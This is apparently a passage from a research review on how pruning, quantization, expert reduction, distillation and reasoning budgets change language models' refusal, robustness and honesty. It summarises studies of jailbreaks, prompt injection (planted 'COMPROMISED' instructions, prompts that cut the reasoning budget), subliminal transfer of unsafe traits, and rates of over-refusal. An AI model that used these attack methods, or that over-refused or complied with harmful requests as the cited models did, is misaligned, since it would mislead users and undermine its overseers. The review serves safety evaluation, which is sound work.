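| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda, unstructured | 77 | 94 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Wanda, 2:4 | 89 | 87 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SparseGPT, unstructured | 78 | 97 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SparseGPT, 2:4 | 92 | 91 | 97 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit AWQ | 93 | 93 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit GPTQ | 87 | 94 | 103 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, distilled (Low-Rank Clone) | 72 | 96 | 102 |

Unstructured pruning with Wanda left Llama's safety score unchanged, but its accuracy on grade-school math problems fell from 77% to 19%. In Qwen, the same pruning cut the safety score to 77, although math accuracy fell only from 87% to 76%. Across all 17 compressed versions they tested, von Rad and colleagues found almost no correlation (-0.04) between retained capability and retained safety. Truthfulness and robustness did tend to fall with capability.

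Qwen's safety score was higher with the 2:4 pattern than with unstructured pruning, even though the pattern did more damage to its math. This may be because a badly damaged model can't give useful help with harmful requests. *Beyond Perplexity* (Xu, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports an extreme case in which Llama 2 13B was heavily pruned by weight size. Its toxicity scores fell close to zero because its output was no longer recognizable language.

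In *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also tested pruned models, but for robustness, ethics, privacy and fairness, not refusal or truthfulness. Pruning with Wanda's 2:4 pattern lowered the robustness score of Llama 3.1 8B from 72% to 47% and that of Qwen2.5 7B from 67% to 56%. Von Rad and colleagues, however, found almost no loss of robustness in Qwen. The two teams gave the pruning software different sample text, which may explain part of the disagreement.

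Lin and colleagues' results also show that an average can hide a large drop on one measure. In the same pruned Llama, the ethics score fell from 81% to 60%, but the fairness score doubled from 36% to 72%, so the overall score dropped by only four points.

### Removing whole layers

Removing whole layers reduced refusal more consistently. In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) removed between an eighth and a quarter of the layers from four chat models with 1.2 to 1.7 billion parameters. The original models refused 66% to 97% of 100 unsafe prompts, and the pruned ones refused 29% to 51%.

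Nonsense, rather than harmful help, probably replaced some of the lost refusals. The pruned models kept at most 7% of their math scores, and two of them could rarely write valid structured data. Dhoka and colleagues counted refusals by searching for 27 phrases near the start of each reply, so an incoherent reply counted as a failure to refuse. The search agreed with human labels on 92% of a sample, but the labels didn't record whether the replies that weren't refusals were harmful.

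### Safety-critical weights

*Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) reported that safety depends on a small share of a model's weights. Pruning might therefore remove refusal by accident while barely affecting anything else. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reported reducing refusal by removing far fewer weights than the 2024 method did.

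In both papers, researchers searched for the weights that matter to refusal, as an attacker might. Ordinary pruning doesn't target those weights, so whether it removes them depends on how they score on general text. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which studied models that read both images and text, found that safety changed sharply as the share of weights removed by Wanda rose from 30% to 50%. But at 50%, the rate of coherent refusals was 32.5% when the researchers also removed 30 components that had seemed critical to safety, and 32.6% when they removed random components instead. Refusal in these models was apparently too widely distributed to depend on those 30 components.

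Pruning can also strengthen refusal if it targets the weights that contribute to unsafe replies. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that this approach raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 55.7% to 93.2%.

### Using fewer experts

Many recent open models are mixtures of experts. Their layers contain dozens of small networks called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. An operator can permanently delete some experts or keep them all and use fewer for each token. *Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) notes that deletion saves memory but not computation per token, and that it lowers quality far more than quantization does.

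Using fewer experts per token takes only a one-line change in common serving software. *SafeStart* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested this on nine models with 472 harmful requests. Its main jailbreak tells the model not to apologize or refuse. With about two thirds of the usual experts, harmful compliance rose from 46.6% to 65.0% in Qwen1.5-MoE, and by 9.5 points in OLMoE and 6.6 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. It fell by 5.3 points in Moonlight and 4.2 in Qwen3 30B. In the three models that became less safe, scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than two points.

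The increase in Qwen1.5-MoE is well supported, since two human annotators measured a rise of 13.6 points when they counted only clearly harmful replies. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite they found a rise of 2.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen1.5-MoE's rate of harmful compliance didn't change when the same requests came without a jailbreak.

One likely cause is how a model combines its experts. The router gives each chosen expert a weight, and some models rescale these weights so that they always add up to the same total. In models that don't, skipping an expert also weakens the layer's combined output. Under this jailbreak, every model without rescaling complied significantly more at some reduced number of experts. Of the four models with rescaling, only Qwen3 did, and only when it used two experts instead of eight, a setting at which its accuracy also collapsed.

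As with rounding, the opening of the reply mattered most. In Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that turned harmful differed from the original reply at the first token. Skipping experts raised this model's harmful compliance, but rounding its weights in the official 4-bit GPTQ build lowered it by 8.5 points, even though that build lost more accuracy than the version with fewer experts.

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also cite a 2026 workshop paper by Szentmiklossy and colleagues, which found that permanently compressing these models degrades safety too. The effect of deleting a particular set of experts is hard to predict. *RAZOR* (2026), a method for choosing which experts to delete, shows that the errors from deleting individual experts can reinforce or cancel each other, so the combined error is not their sum. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) trains hazardous knowledge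 into experts that a developer can then delete, but part of that knowledge stays in other weights.

### Distillation is new training

A quantized model's weights get closer to the original's as the number of bits increases. Distillation has no equivalent setting. A student usually has fewer weights than its teacher, so more training can't make their weights match. It can only bring the student's outputs closer to the teacher's on the training prompts. On other prompts, including harmful ones, the student's behavior can change in any direction.

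A distilled model may therefore be unsafe because it lost refusals it already had, never learned to refuse, or copied a fault from its teacher.

### Students that lose their refusals

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, started with three small chat models that already refused most harmful requests. They distilled a larger model from the same company into each one, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. The students trained to minimize

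*L* = ½ *L*<sub>answer</sub> + ½ *L*<sub>teacher</sub>,

where *L*<sub>answer</sub> is high when the student gives the reference answer a low probability, and *L*<sub>teacher</sub> is high when its next-token probabilities differ from the teacher's. Neither term penalizes the student for ceasing to refuse harmful requests, because the training data contain none.

The training prompts were either in plain text or in each model's chat format. All the tests in the next table used the chat format. The table gives the rate of harmful compliance on two sets of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. The last column is for students trained on the same reference answers without a teacher.

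| Student and test | Before | Distilled, plain text | Distilled, chat format | No teacher, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
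| Qwen2.5 3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Distillation in the chat format made every student less safe on both SORRY-Bench and HarmBench. Training without a teacher reduced safety as much for Qwen on both tests and for Gemma on SORRY-Bench, so most of the loss in those cases probably came from further training on harmless chats. The teacher seems to have mattered more for Llama and Gemma on HarmBench. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026), a study of training models to reason briefly, similarly suggests that distillation may partly overwrite safety training.

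Training on plain text reduced safety less, but the test format may explain part of the difference. When Budathoki and colleagues also removed the chat format from the test, the Gemma student trained on plain text complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Llama and Qwen students also became less safe on that test. So training on plain text protects safety only weakly if users can send prompts outside the chat format.

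Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format matters more than the teacher's, but their mixed-format results only weakly support this. On SORRY-Bench, Gemma's harmful compliance was 18.3% when only the student used the chat format and 16.9% when only the teacher did. It reached 51.4% only when both did.

They also compared each student's refusal direction before and after distillation. Students trained on plain text kept nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities of 0.97 to 0.99, while those trained in the chat format had similarities of 0.53 to 0.75. The Llama student trained on plain text had a similarity of 0.97 but complied with more than twice as many HarmBench requests as it had before distillation. A distilled model, like a quantized one, can therefore keep its refusal direction and still refuse less often.

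### Learning from a safer teacher

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three chat models to imitate a safer teacher model, OpenAI's o1-mini, using its replies to 28,190 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then tested each trained model on 3,150 different harmful prompts, also in ten languages, with GPT-4o as the judge. The teacher gave unsafe replies to 3.1% of the test prompts.

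| Student | Unsafe replies before | After training on all replies | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with different random seeds, training on all the replies again made Gemma and Qwen less safe, but Llama's small increase did not replicate.

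This is probably because many of the teacher's replies were not plain refusals. An automated judge classified about a third of them as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject, such as a controversial historical event, without giving harmful help. A student may learn from these to engage with such requests without learning where the teacher stops. Training only on simple refusals left Llama and Qwen safer than they were at the start, but Gemma still became less safe. The filtered training set was also smaller, so a random subset of the same size would be a useful control.

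The students' math accuracy also fell by about 5 to 8 points and did not fully recover with simple refusals. The training evidently affected more than how they handled harmful requests.

### Students without safety training

A student that starts as a base model has no trained refusals to lose, so it depends on the refusals in its teacher's text. This matters for openly released reasoning models because developers often make small ones, such as DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, by training on a larger model's written reasoning. Von Rad and colleagues tested the Llama-based R1-Distill models with 8 and 70 billion parameters only for capability, so those results don't show how well the models refuse.

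Dhoka and colleagues provide indirect evidence with one of their pruned models. They removed a quarter of the layers from Qwen2.5 1.5B and retrained it on replies from the unpruned original, a form of distillation. The original refused 97% of unsafe prompts, but also 51% of harmless ones. When the training text included the original's replies to harmful requests, the retrained model regained the original's caution and refused 59% of harmless prompts. Without those replies, it refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. The model had received safety training before pruning, so a distilled model that never had any might refuse even less.

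The same uncertainty affects the distilled models in von Rad and colleagues' comparison. The two Minitron students are versions of Llama 3.1 8B with about half the depth or width removed. Their safety scores of 86 and 84 reflect both this pruning and whatever they learned about refusing from the distillation text.

### Students that copy a teacher's faults

A student can also learn unsafe behavior from text that contains no visible sign of it. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this by training students on filtered data from teachers with unsafe traits. Unsafe behavior in the students rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. In another, where the students' tool calls actually ran, it was 20 points higher than in controls trained on data in the same format.

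The students scored within three points of the baseline model on three capability tests, so an accuracy check would not have revealed the problem. The size of the effect varied widely between training runs. A teacher trained to be unsafe only after a particular trigger didn't pass on this behavior, but the teacher itself had learned it only weakly.

*Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) weakened a teacher's safety by altering its internal activity and found that the weakness could spread to students through harmless training text. It recommends testing students with adversarial prompts, especially when they share the teacher's base architecture. Both papers used deliberately unsafe teachers, so they don't show how often students inherit an ordinary teacher's smaller faults.

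### What a size-matched control would show

A distilled model usually differs from its teacher in both size and training, so comparing the two can't show which difference made it less safe. A control model the same size as the distilled model could separate the effects of size and training.

Suppose a 7-billion-parameter teacher refuses 90% of harmful requests and its 4-billion-parameter student refuses 65%. The control is another 4-billion-parameter model given the same safety training as the teacher. If the control refuses 85%, about 5 points of the 25-point gap are due to size and the other 20 to the way the student was made. If the control also refuses only 65%, distillation did no extra harm.

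Budathoki and Zhang and their colleagues compared each student with itself before distillation, so size can't explain the refusals those students lost. Comparing a Minitron or Low-Rank Clone student only with its larger source doesn't rule out size as an explanation.

Lin and colleagues matched models roughly by memory instead. A 4-bit build of Qwen2.5 1.5B needs about as much memory for its weights as a 16-bit model with half a billion parameters. The 4-bit build scored 67% for robustness, while four small models trained at their own size scored 48% to 62%. This suggests that compressing a larger model can give better robustness than using a small one, but it doesn't show which would refuse more harmful requests.

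The student's scores improved when Qwen2.5 7B was distilled into Qwen2.5 3B, and the paper credits the stronger teacher. The student's robustness rose from 68.8% to 69.9%, but the teacher's was only 67.1%, so the student can't have gained simply by matching a more robust teacher. The extra training on instructions might have helped by itself. Training another copy of Qwen2.5 3B on the same instructions without the teacher would test this.

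## Refusal when the reasoning budget is varied

An effort setting or a cutoff changes how long a model reasons without changing its weights, so researchers can test the same model at several budgets. The effect of more reasoning depends heavily on what the model has to notice. It helps models resist instructions hidden in a document and recognize harmful aims that the user never states. It has little effect on how often models refuse plainly harmful requests, and it makes some models comply more often with disguised ones.

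### Early results from o1

OpenAI published the first large test in January 2025. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) attacked o1-preview and o1-mini, two of the company's first reasoning models, while varying the amount of reasoning requested. They didn't train the models to resist the attacks.

Most of the tasks in "Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness" did not involve refusal. In one, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker controlled that text and tried to make the model answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model looked up a fact on a web page where the attacker had planted instructions to output "COMPROMISED". For a given amount of attacker effort, attacks usually succeeded less often as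 the model reasoned longer, and in many cases the success rate approached zero.

As a model reasons more, its resistance to an attack can fall before it rises. The "seven times" attack failed when the model reasoned very little, worked better with somewhat more reasoning, and failed again with a lot. Zaremba and colleagues think the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern.

Zaremba and colleagues found mixed results for harmful requests. When they combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful requests, the model's safety score improved almost steadily with more reasoning. The score averaged the worst 10% of replies to each request, so it reflects an attacker who knows which jailbreaks work best. But when a second AI could rewrite a request up to 25 times, it jailbroke the model within a few attempts at every level of reasoning.

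They blame the second result mostly on the grading. The rewriting AI often began by removing the harmful intent, for example by turning a request for help with hiding a dangerous plan into a general question about online privacy. Answering the new question may not break any rule, but the grader still compared the answer with the original request. If they are right, the test can't show whether more reasoning helps against rewording.

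Zaremba and colleagues also had forty people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. The testers found 20 successful prompts at each level, which the researchers then tried at the other levels.

| Reasoning level | Success of attacks found at other levels | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (least) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
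| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (most) | 19% | 22.6 |

The lowest reasoning level was clearly the easiest to attack. Attacks at levels 2 to 4 took about the same number of attempts, so cutting the reasoning budget may have little effect on refusal until the budget gets very small.

An attacker may also be able to reduce the reasoning budget. One of the testers' prompts got the model to reason less, which made other attacks more likely to work. The prompt was much more effective on o1-mini than on o1-preview. Operators can at least watch for this attack, because unusually short reasoning is easy to detect.

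### Tests on small open models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) ran similar tests on 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They used budget forcing, the truncation method from *s1*, with budgets from 100 to 16,000 tokens. If a model tried to stop before using up its budget, they added the word "Wait" to keep it going.

QwQ-32B ignored about 35% of planted instructions when it reasoned for 100 tokens and about 75% when it reasoned for 16,000. With longer reasoning, it also kept a secret contained in its prompt about 80% of the time, up from 60%. In both tasks the prompt told the model what to guard against, so a model that reasoned for longer could check its plans against an explicit rule.

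Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of harmful requests at every reasoning budget Wu and colleagues tested, even 100 tokens. This fits the prediction that a safe default should survive a small budget. But the model still complied with about 30% of the requests after 16,000 tokens of reasoning, so a larger budget won't necessarily fix a weak default.

The benefits reversed when Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning instead of the final reply. R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning was free of the planted instruction's effects about 90% of the time with 100 tokens, but less than 20% of the time with 16,000. On harmful requests, the models' scores fell by 20–40%.

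Wu and colleagues explain this with a simple calculation. If every token has at least a probability *p* of being unsafe, the chance that *L* tokens include at least one unsafe token is at least

1 - (1 - *p*)<sup>*L*</sup>.

For example, if *p* is one in 10,000, the chance is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Part of the decline therefore occurs just because there is more text to score.

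The harm from unsafe content in the reasoning depends on who can read it and what they want from it. Someone who plants an instruction usually wants to change the model's final output, so the instruction may do no harm if it appears only in the reasoning. But if users can read the reasoning, any secret in it has leaked, and they can copy dangerous instructions from it even if the model refuses in its final reply. A product that shows its reasoning could therefore become safer with a smaller reasoning budget.

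Hiding the reasoning doesn't help if the model can use tools while it reasons, because it may take a harmful action before it writes a reply. Wu and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they could call tools while reasoning. Phi-4-reasoning avoided unsafe calls 100% of the time with a reasoning budget of 100 tokens, but only about 87% of the time with 8,000. The models had no real tools, so this demonstrates the risk but doesn't estimate its size.

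### Whether robust models gain most

Zaremba and colleagues found that extra reasoning gave only limited protection against images altered to mislead a model. To explain this, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that extra reasoning helps more when an attacked input resembles the model's training data. A model has to understand an input fairly well before it can reason about which rules apply, so models that are already robust should gain the most.

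Among the tested models that read both images and text, one built on gpt-oss-20b gained little from longer reasoning until the part that processes images was retrained to withstand altered images. After that, longer reasoning helped it significantly.

In another test, the researchers told models to ignore any text in an image, then altered the image to make the models repeat that text. They measured resistance by the attack's loss, which is higher when a model resists better. After 100 attack steps, the instruction had raised the loss from 13.5 to 21.2 in the most robust model but lowered it from 6.4 to 2.9 in the least robust one.

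None of these tests measured refusal. If the same pattern holds for refusal, a compressed model that refuses less firmly than its original would also benefit less from extra reasoning, and an operator couldn't make up for heavy compression with a larger reasoning budget. Testing this would require varying compression and the reasoning budget together.

### Predicting refusal before the reasoning starts

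In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) question whether models use their reasoning at all when deciding whether to refuse. They tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on 2,500 harmful prompts and several thousand harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

They first trained a simple classifier to predict whether each model would eventually refuse, using the model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.84 and 0.95. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen refusal higher than a randomly chosen case of compliance, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only the first word of the reasoning did little better than chance. The activity that predicted refusal appeared near the end of the prompt, just before the model began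 to write.

A classifier could predict refusals well by detecting how obviously harmful each prompt is, even if the model still needed its reasoning to decide whether to refuse. Accurate predictions therefore don't prove that the model had already decided.

Ri and colleagues then looked at how early the outcome becomes fixed. They generated eight pieces of reasoning for each prompt, cut them off at various points, and sampled eight final replies from each shortened version. If *q* is the share of those replies that refuse, their measure of disagreement is the average of

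4*q*(1 - *q*).

This measure is 0 when all the replies agree, 0.19 when 95% agree, and 1 when they split evenly. After 20% of the reasoning, it was already below 0.2 in every model.

Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after this point, but their measure isn't enough to establish that. It compares replies from the same shortened reasoning with each other, not with replies from the full reasoning. If all eight replies complied at the 20% mark and all eight refused at the end, the measure would be zero both times. Mo and colleagues found a similar problem in mathematics, where a model could give the same wrong answer many times before correcting itself.

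Other results in the same paper are evidence against frequent late reversals. Ri and colleagues had three other AI models label each sentence of the reasoning as leaning toward refusal, toward compliance or neither. Only 15% to 34% of the reasoning samples switched between refusal and compliance, and 71% to 92% of those switches had no significant effect on the final reply. The switches that did have an effect almost always moved the reply in the direction the reasoning text suggested. The models can therefore deliberate about whether to refuse, but they seldom do so.

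Finally, they compared the models with reasoning turned on and off, using 32 replies per prompt in each setting. The majority decision stayed the same for 70% to 97% of prompts, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With reasoning on, Qwen, Olmo and Phi tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless prompts, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both harmful compliance and over-refusal.

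This is evidence against the prediction that more reasoning reduces both kinds of error. Reasoning mostly changed how cautious these four models were and didn't make them consistently better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

Adding safety reminders to the reasoning had a similar effect. When Ri and colleagues made Olmo begin its reasoning with a short sentence about thinking of safety first, harmful compliance fell from 70.6% to 30.7%, but over-refusal rose from 21.2% to 49.1%.

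### Harm that the model has to infer

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) found much larger benefits from reasoning. The study tested whether models refuse requests when they have to infer the harmful aim. With short inputs, all 15 models replied safely to every request with an explicit harmful aim. When the aim was only implied, the average rate of safe replies fell to between 52% and 60%, depending on the kind of inference required.

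They then varied the effort setting of gpt-oss-20b on 900 inputs with implied aims, each about 16,000 tokens long:

| Effort | Average length of reasoning | Safe replies | Failed to recognize the harm | Gave a warning but complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 311 characters | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 1,949 characters | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 3,884 characters | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

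Most of the gain came from recognizing the harm more often. The returns diminished, as the theory predicts. The safe share rose by about 32 percentage points for every extra 1,000 characters of reasoning between low and medium effort, and by about 8 points between medium and high effort.

When Fu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b similar inputs that implied harmless aims, it identified the aim at least 95% of the time. Its failures on the harmful versions therefore seem to come mostly from not judging aims that it could infer.

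How much reasoning effort a model needs to respond safely depends on the length of the input. In the larger gpt-oss-120b, the share of safe responses to short inputs was 72% at low effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. With inputs of 64,000 tokens, it was 12%, 40% and 63%. A developer who tested only short inputs might conclude that medium effort is as safe as high effort, then deploy the model to read long documents, where the safe share is 23 points lower at medium effort.

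Fu and colleagues used a lenient standard for the safe shares in this study. They counted a reply as unsafe only if the judge gave it the highest of five harm scores, so a reply that gave partial help could still count as safe.

### Whether the reasoning text causes the refusal

Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2026), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, tested whether the text of a model's reasoning affects whether it refuses. They gave four open models about 2,400 harmful and borderline prompts, generated five pieces of reasoning for each prompt, and sampled five replies from each piece. They scored every reply from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance.

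If the reasoning had no effect, replies to one prompt would vary just as much with the same reasoning as with different reasoning. The table gives the average standard deviation of the scores in each case:

| Model | Different reasoning | Same reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

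Keeping the reasoning the same across runs made the outcome more consistent in every model. Each run on a prompt starts from the same internal state, so when one run ends in refusal and another in compliance, the difference must come from the text the model generates in between.

This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' early predictions. Their classifier compares different prompts, while Yamaguchi and colleagues compare repeated runs on the same prompt. Most prompts get nearly the same response every time, especially from GPT-OSS-20B, so a classifier can do well without seeing the reasoning. The reasoning matters most for the minority of prompts whose responses vary between runs.

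Even when the outcome depends on the reasoning, that reasoning may not involve weighing whether to comply. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 prompts per model for which this dependence was strong. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence of the reasoning often determined the outcome. For a request about identity theft, the average compliance score was 0.98 when the first sentence considered how someone might commit the crime, and 0.00 when it noted that someone was asking how to commit it.

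The same two openings gave scores of 1.00 and 0.13 in the distilled Qwen model, which had learned from the same teacher. The students may have learned from the teacher to associate certain openings with refusal without learning to reason about the request.

In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome became fixed more gradually during the reasoning. This may be because OpenAI trained the model to reason about its safety policies, although it is also larger than the distilled models. On prompts like these, cutting the reasoning short after a few sentences would probably change few of the distilled Llama's decisions but more of GPT-OSS-20B's.

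### Comparing explicit and inferred harm

The theory predicts that reasoning helps a model refuse only when the harm isn't explicit, which may reconcile these findings. Wu and colleagues found flat refusal rates for harmful requests, while Fu and colleagues found steep gains in refusal when the harm was implied.

The explanation that reasoning helps models see through disguised requests doesn't fully account for the results from Ri and colleagues. Of their 2,500 harmful prompts, 2,000 were jailbreaks from WildJailbreak, which disguise the harm, and the other 500 were adversarial prompts written by experts. Reasoning should therefore have helped, but three of the four models tended to comply more often with it turned on.

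A disguised request may differ from an implied one because its aim is often still in the text, inside a story or role-play. The model might recognize the aim as it reads, then reason its way into accepting the cover story. When the aim is only implied, the model has to infer it from the parts of the request before it can recognize it. This explanation is plausible, but none of the three studies tested it.

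Differences between models may explain just as much of the conflict. The effort results from Fu and colleagues come from GPT-OSS models, and GPT-OSS-20B was the only model in Ri and colleagues' comparison that tended to refuse more with reasoning on. Both groups therefore found that this model complies with fewer harmful requests when it reasons more, and the conflict is mainly between GPT-OSS and the other models. Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that GPT-OSS-20B's decisions formed gradually.

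However, Ri and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B also refused more harmless prompts when it reasoned, so some of its improvement on implied aims could come from general caution. The large fall in unrecognized harm suggests that caution isn't the whole explanation, but testers would need to measure over-refusal at each effort setting to find out how much caution contributes.

Ri and colleagues measured progress through the reasoning as a percentage, and 20% of a long piece of reasoning can be longer than an entire short one. At high effort, gpt-oss-20b wrote an average of 3,884 characters on the implied aims. A fifth of that is about 777 characters, more than twice its average at low effort. So a decision settled early in a long piece of reasoning could still take more reasoning than the model writes at low effort.

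A better test would use three versions of each harmful request (plain, disguised and implied), along with harmless counterparts, and run several models on them at the same reasoning lengths. If the type of harm matters most, Qwen3-8B should also refuse more implied requests as it reasons longer. If training matters most, the gains should appear mainly in models like GPT-OSS-20B.

The classifier from Ri and colleagues could provide another check. If models discover the harm in implied requests only by reasoning, the classifier should be less accurate on those requests. Ri and colleagues mention a similar pattern in ordinary problem-solving, where other researchers could often read a model's final answer from its early activity on easy questions, but much less often on hard ones.

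### Models trained to reason briefly

Developers can also train a model to write shorter reasoning, which changes its weights. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* compares several ways of shortening the reasoning of Qwen3-8B. The refusal score is the percentage of replies to 400 harmful requests that Llama Guard 3, an automated judge, classified as safe.

| Version | Refusal score | Average reasoning tokens |
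|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.8 | 682 |
| L1-Exact | 58.8 | 553 |
| L1-Max | 58.0 | 505 |
| TokenSkip | 65.3 | 500 |
| Preference training | 65.0 | 648 |
| "Be concise." added to the system prompt | 63.0 | 880 |

L1 puts a target length in the prompt. L1-Exact aims for that length, while L1-Max treats it as an upper limit. TokenSkip leaves out some reasoning tokens. Preference training uses pairs of replies in which the better reply is also the shorter one.

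Shorter reasoning alone can't explain the lower scores. L1-Max and TokenSkip used almost the same number of tokens, but their scores differ by more than 7 points. Telling the model to be concise made its reasoning longer on these requests, yet its score still fell. With only 400 requests, the declines of 3 or 4 points for TokenSkip and preference training could be due to chance, but the declines of 10 points or more for the L1 models are less likely to be.

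The L1 models were also less safe as agents. On a set of harmful tasks that required planning and tool use, the completion rate was 61.7% for L1-Exact, compared with 55.5% for the original model and 54.3% for TokenSkip. Yet L1-Exact improved on a multilingual knowledge test, from 65.9% to 68.2%, so a developer who checked only that test would have thought the training had improved the model.

Results from another model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, show even more clearly that a model can reason briefly and still refuse. The original model scored 71.5 and used an average of 1,378 reasoning tokens. Preference training cut its reasoning to 376 tokens and raised the score to 82.2. Merging models by averaging their weights cut reasoning to 224 tokens and raised the score to 75.2. A different merging method, TIES, cut reasoning to 439 tokens but lowered the score to 64.0.

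The training's other effects on the model probably matter more for refusal than the number of tokens it saves. L1's reward, for instance, does not include refusal. The model's score before training also matters. L1-Exact lowered the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter model by only 1.2 points, but that model started at just 21.5.

With L1, a tester can also separate the effect of training from the effect of short reasoning by asking the trained model for a longer target length. If Qwen3-8B's refusal score recovered with more tokens, short reasoning would be at least part of the cause. If the score stayed near 58, the cause would be the change in the weights, and a larger reasoning budget would not restore refusals.

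## Honesty and instruction-following under compression and short reasoning

A model may give a false answer because it doesn't know the truth or because something in the prompt leads it to say something else. It may also answer confidently when it should admit that it isn't sure. Compression and short reasoning could affect these three problems differently. If a quantized model states that Sydney is the capital of Australia, rounding may have damaged the stored fact. But if the model still represents the statement as false internally, it has kept the knowledge and isn't reporting it.

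Most 4-bit models judge simple facts and follow simple instructions about as well as the original models, but some 2-bit models do worse. Compressing the attention state can also make a model ignore part of its prompt. Longer reasoning led several models to recommend honesty more often, but it made others worse at following exact instructions.

### True and false statements

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) asked chat models to label statements as true or false. Most were simple factual claims about topics such as cities, chemical symbols and Spanish words. Some were plain, some contained "not", and some joined two claims with "and" or "or". A separate set of 4,450 common-sense claims included many that were ambiguous or controversial.

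They compared the original models with 4-bit AWQ and GPTQ builds and with 2-bit builds made by AQLM, a method that replaces groups of weights with entries from shared codebooks. The label "1x16" means one 16-bit codebook, and "2x8" means two 8-bit ones. The table gives the percentage of correct labels for some of the models:

| Model and build | Plain | With "not" | With "and" | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
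| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 97 | 93 | 95 | 77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit AWQ | 95 | 92 | 90 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 4-bit GPTQ | 97 | 93 | 95 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit AQLM 1x16 | 85 | 92 | 91 | 76 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2-bit AQLM 2x8 | 68 | 49 | 81 | 73 |
| Mistral2 7B, original | 95 | 86 | 81 | 75 |
| Mistral2 7B, 2-bit AQLM 2x8 | 77 | 53 | 60 | 65 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 96 | 93 | 92 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, 4-bit AWQ | 94 | 90 | 74 | 70 |
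| Qwen2.5 14B, 4-bit GPTQ | 96 | 93 | 93 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, original | 98 | 97 | 97 | 79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 2-bit AQLM 1x16 | 97 | 95 | 93 | 75 |

Most 4-bit builds lost only a few points. The exception is the AWQ build of Qwen2.5 14B, which lost 18 points on "and" statements, while the GPTQ build of the same model lost nothing. As with refusal, the number of bits doesn't determine the result. The "or" statements are a poor test of the smaller models because several of the original models already scored close to chance, including Llama 3.1 8B at 56%.

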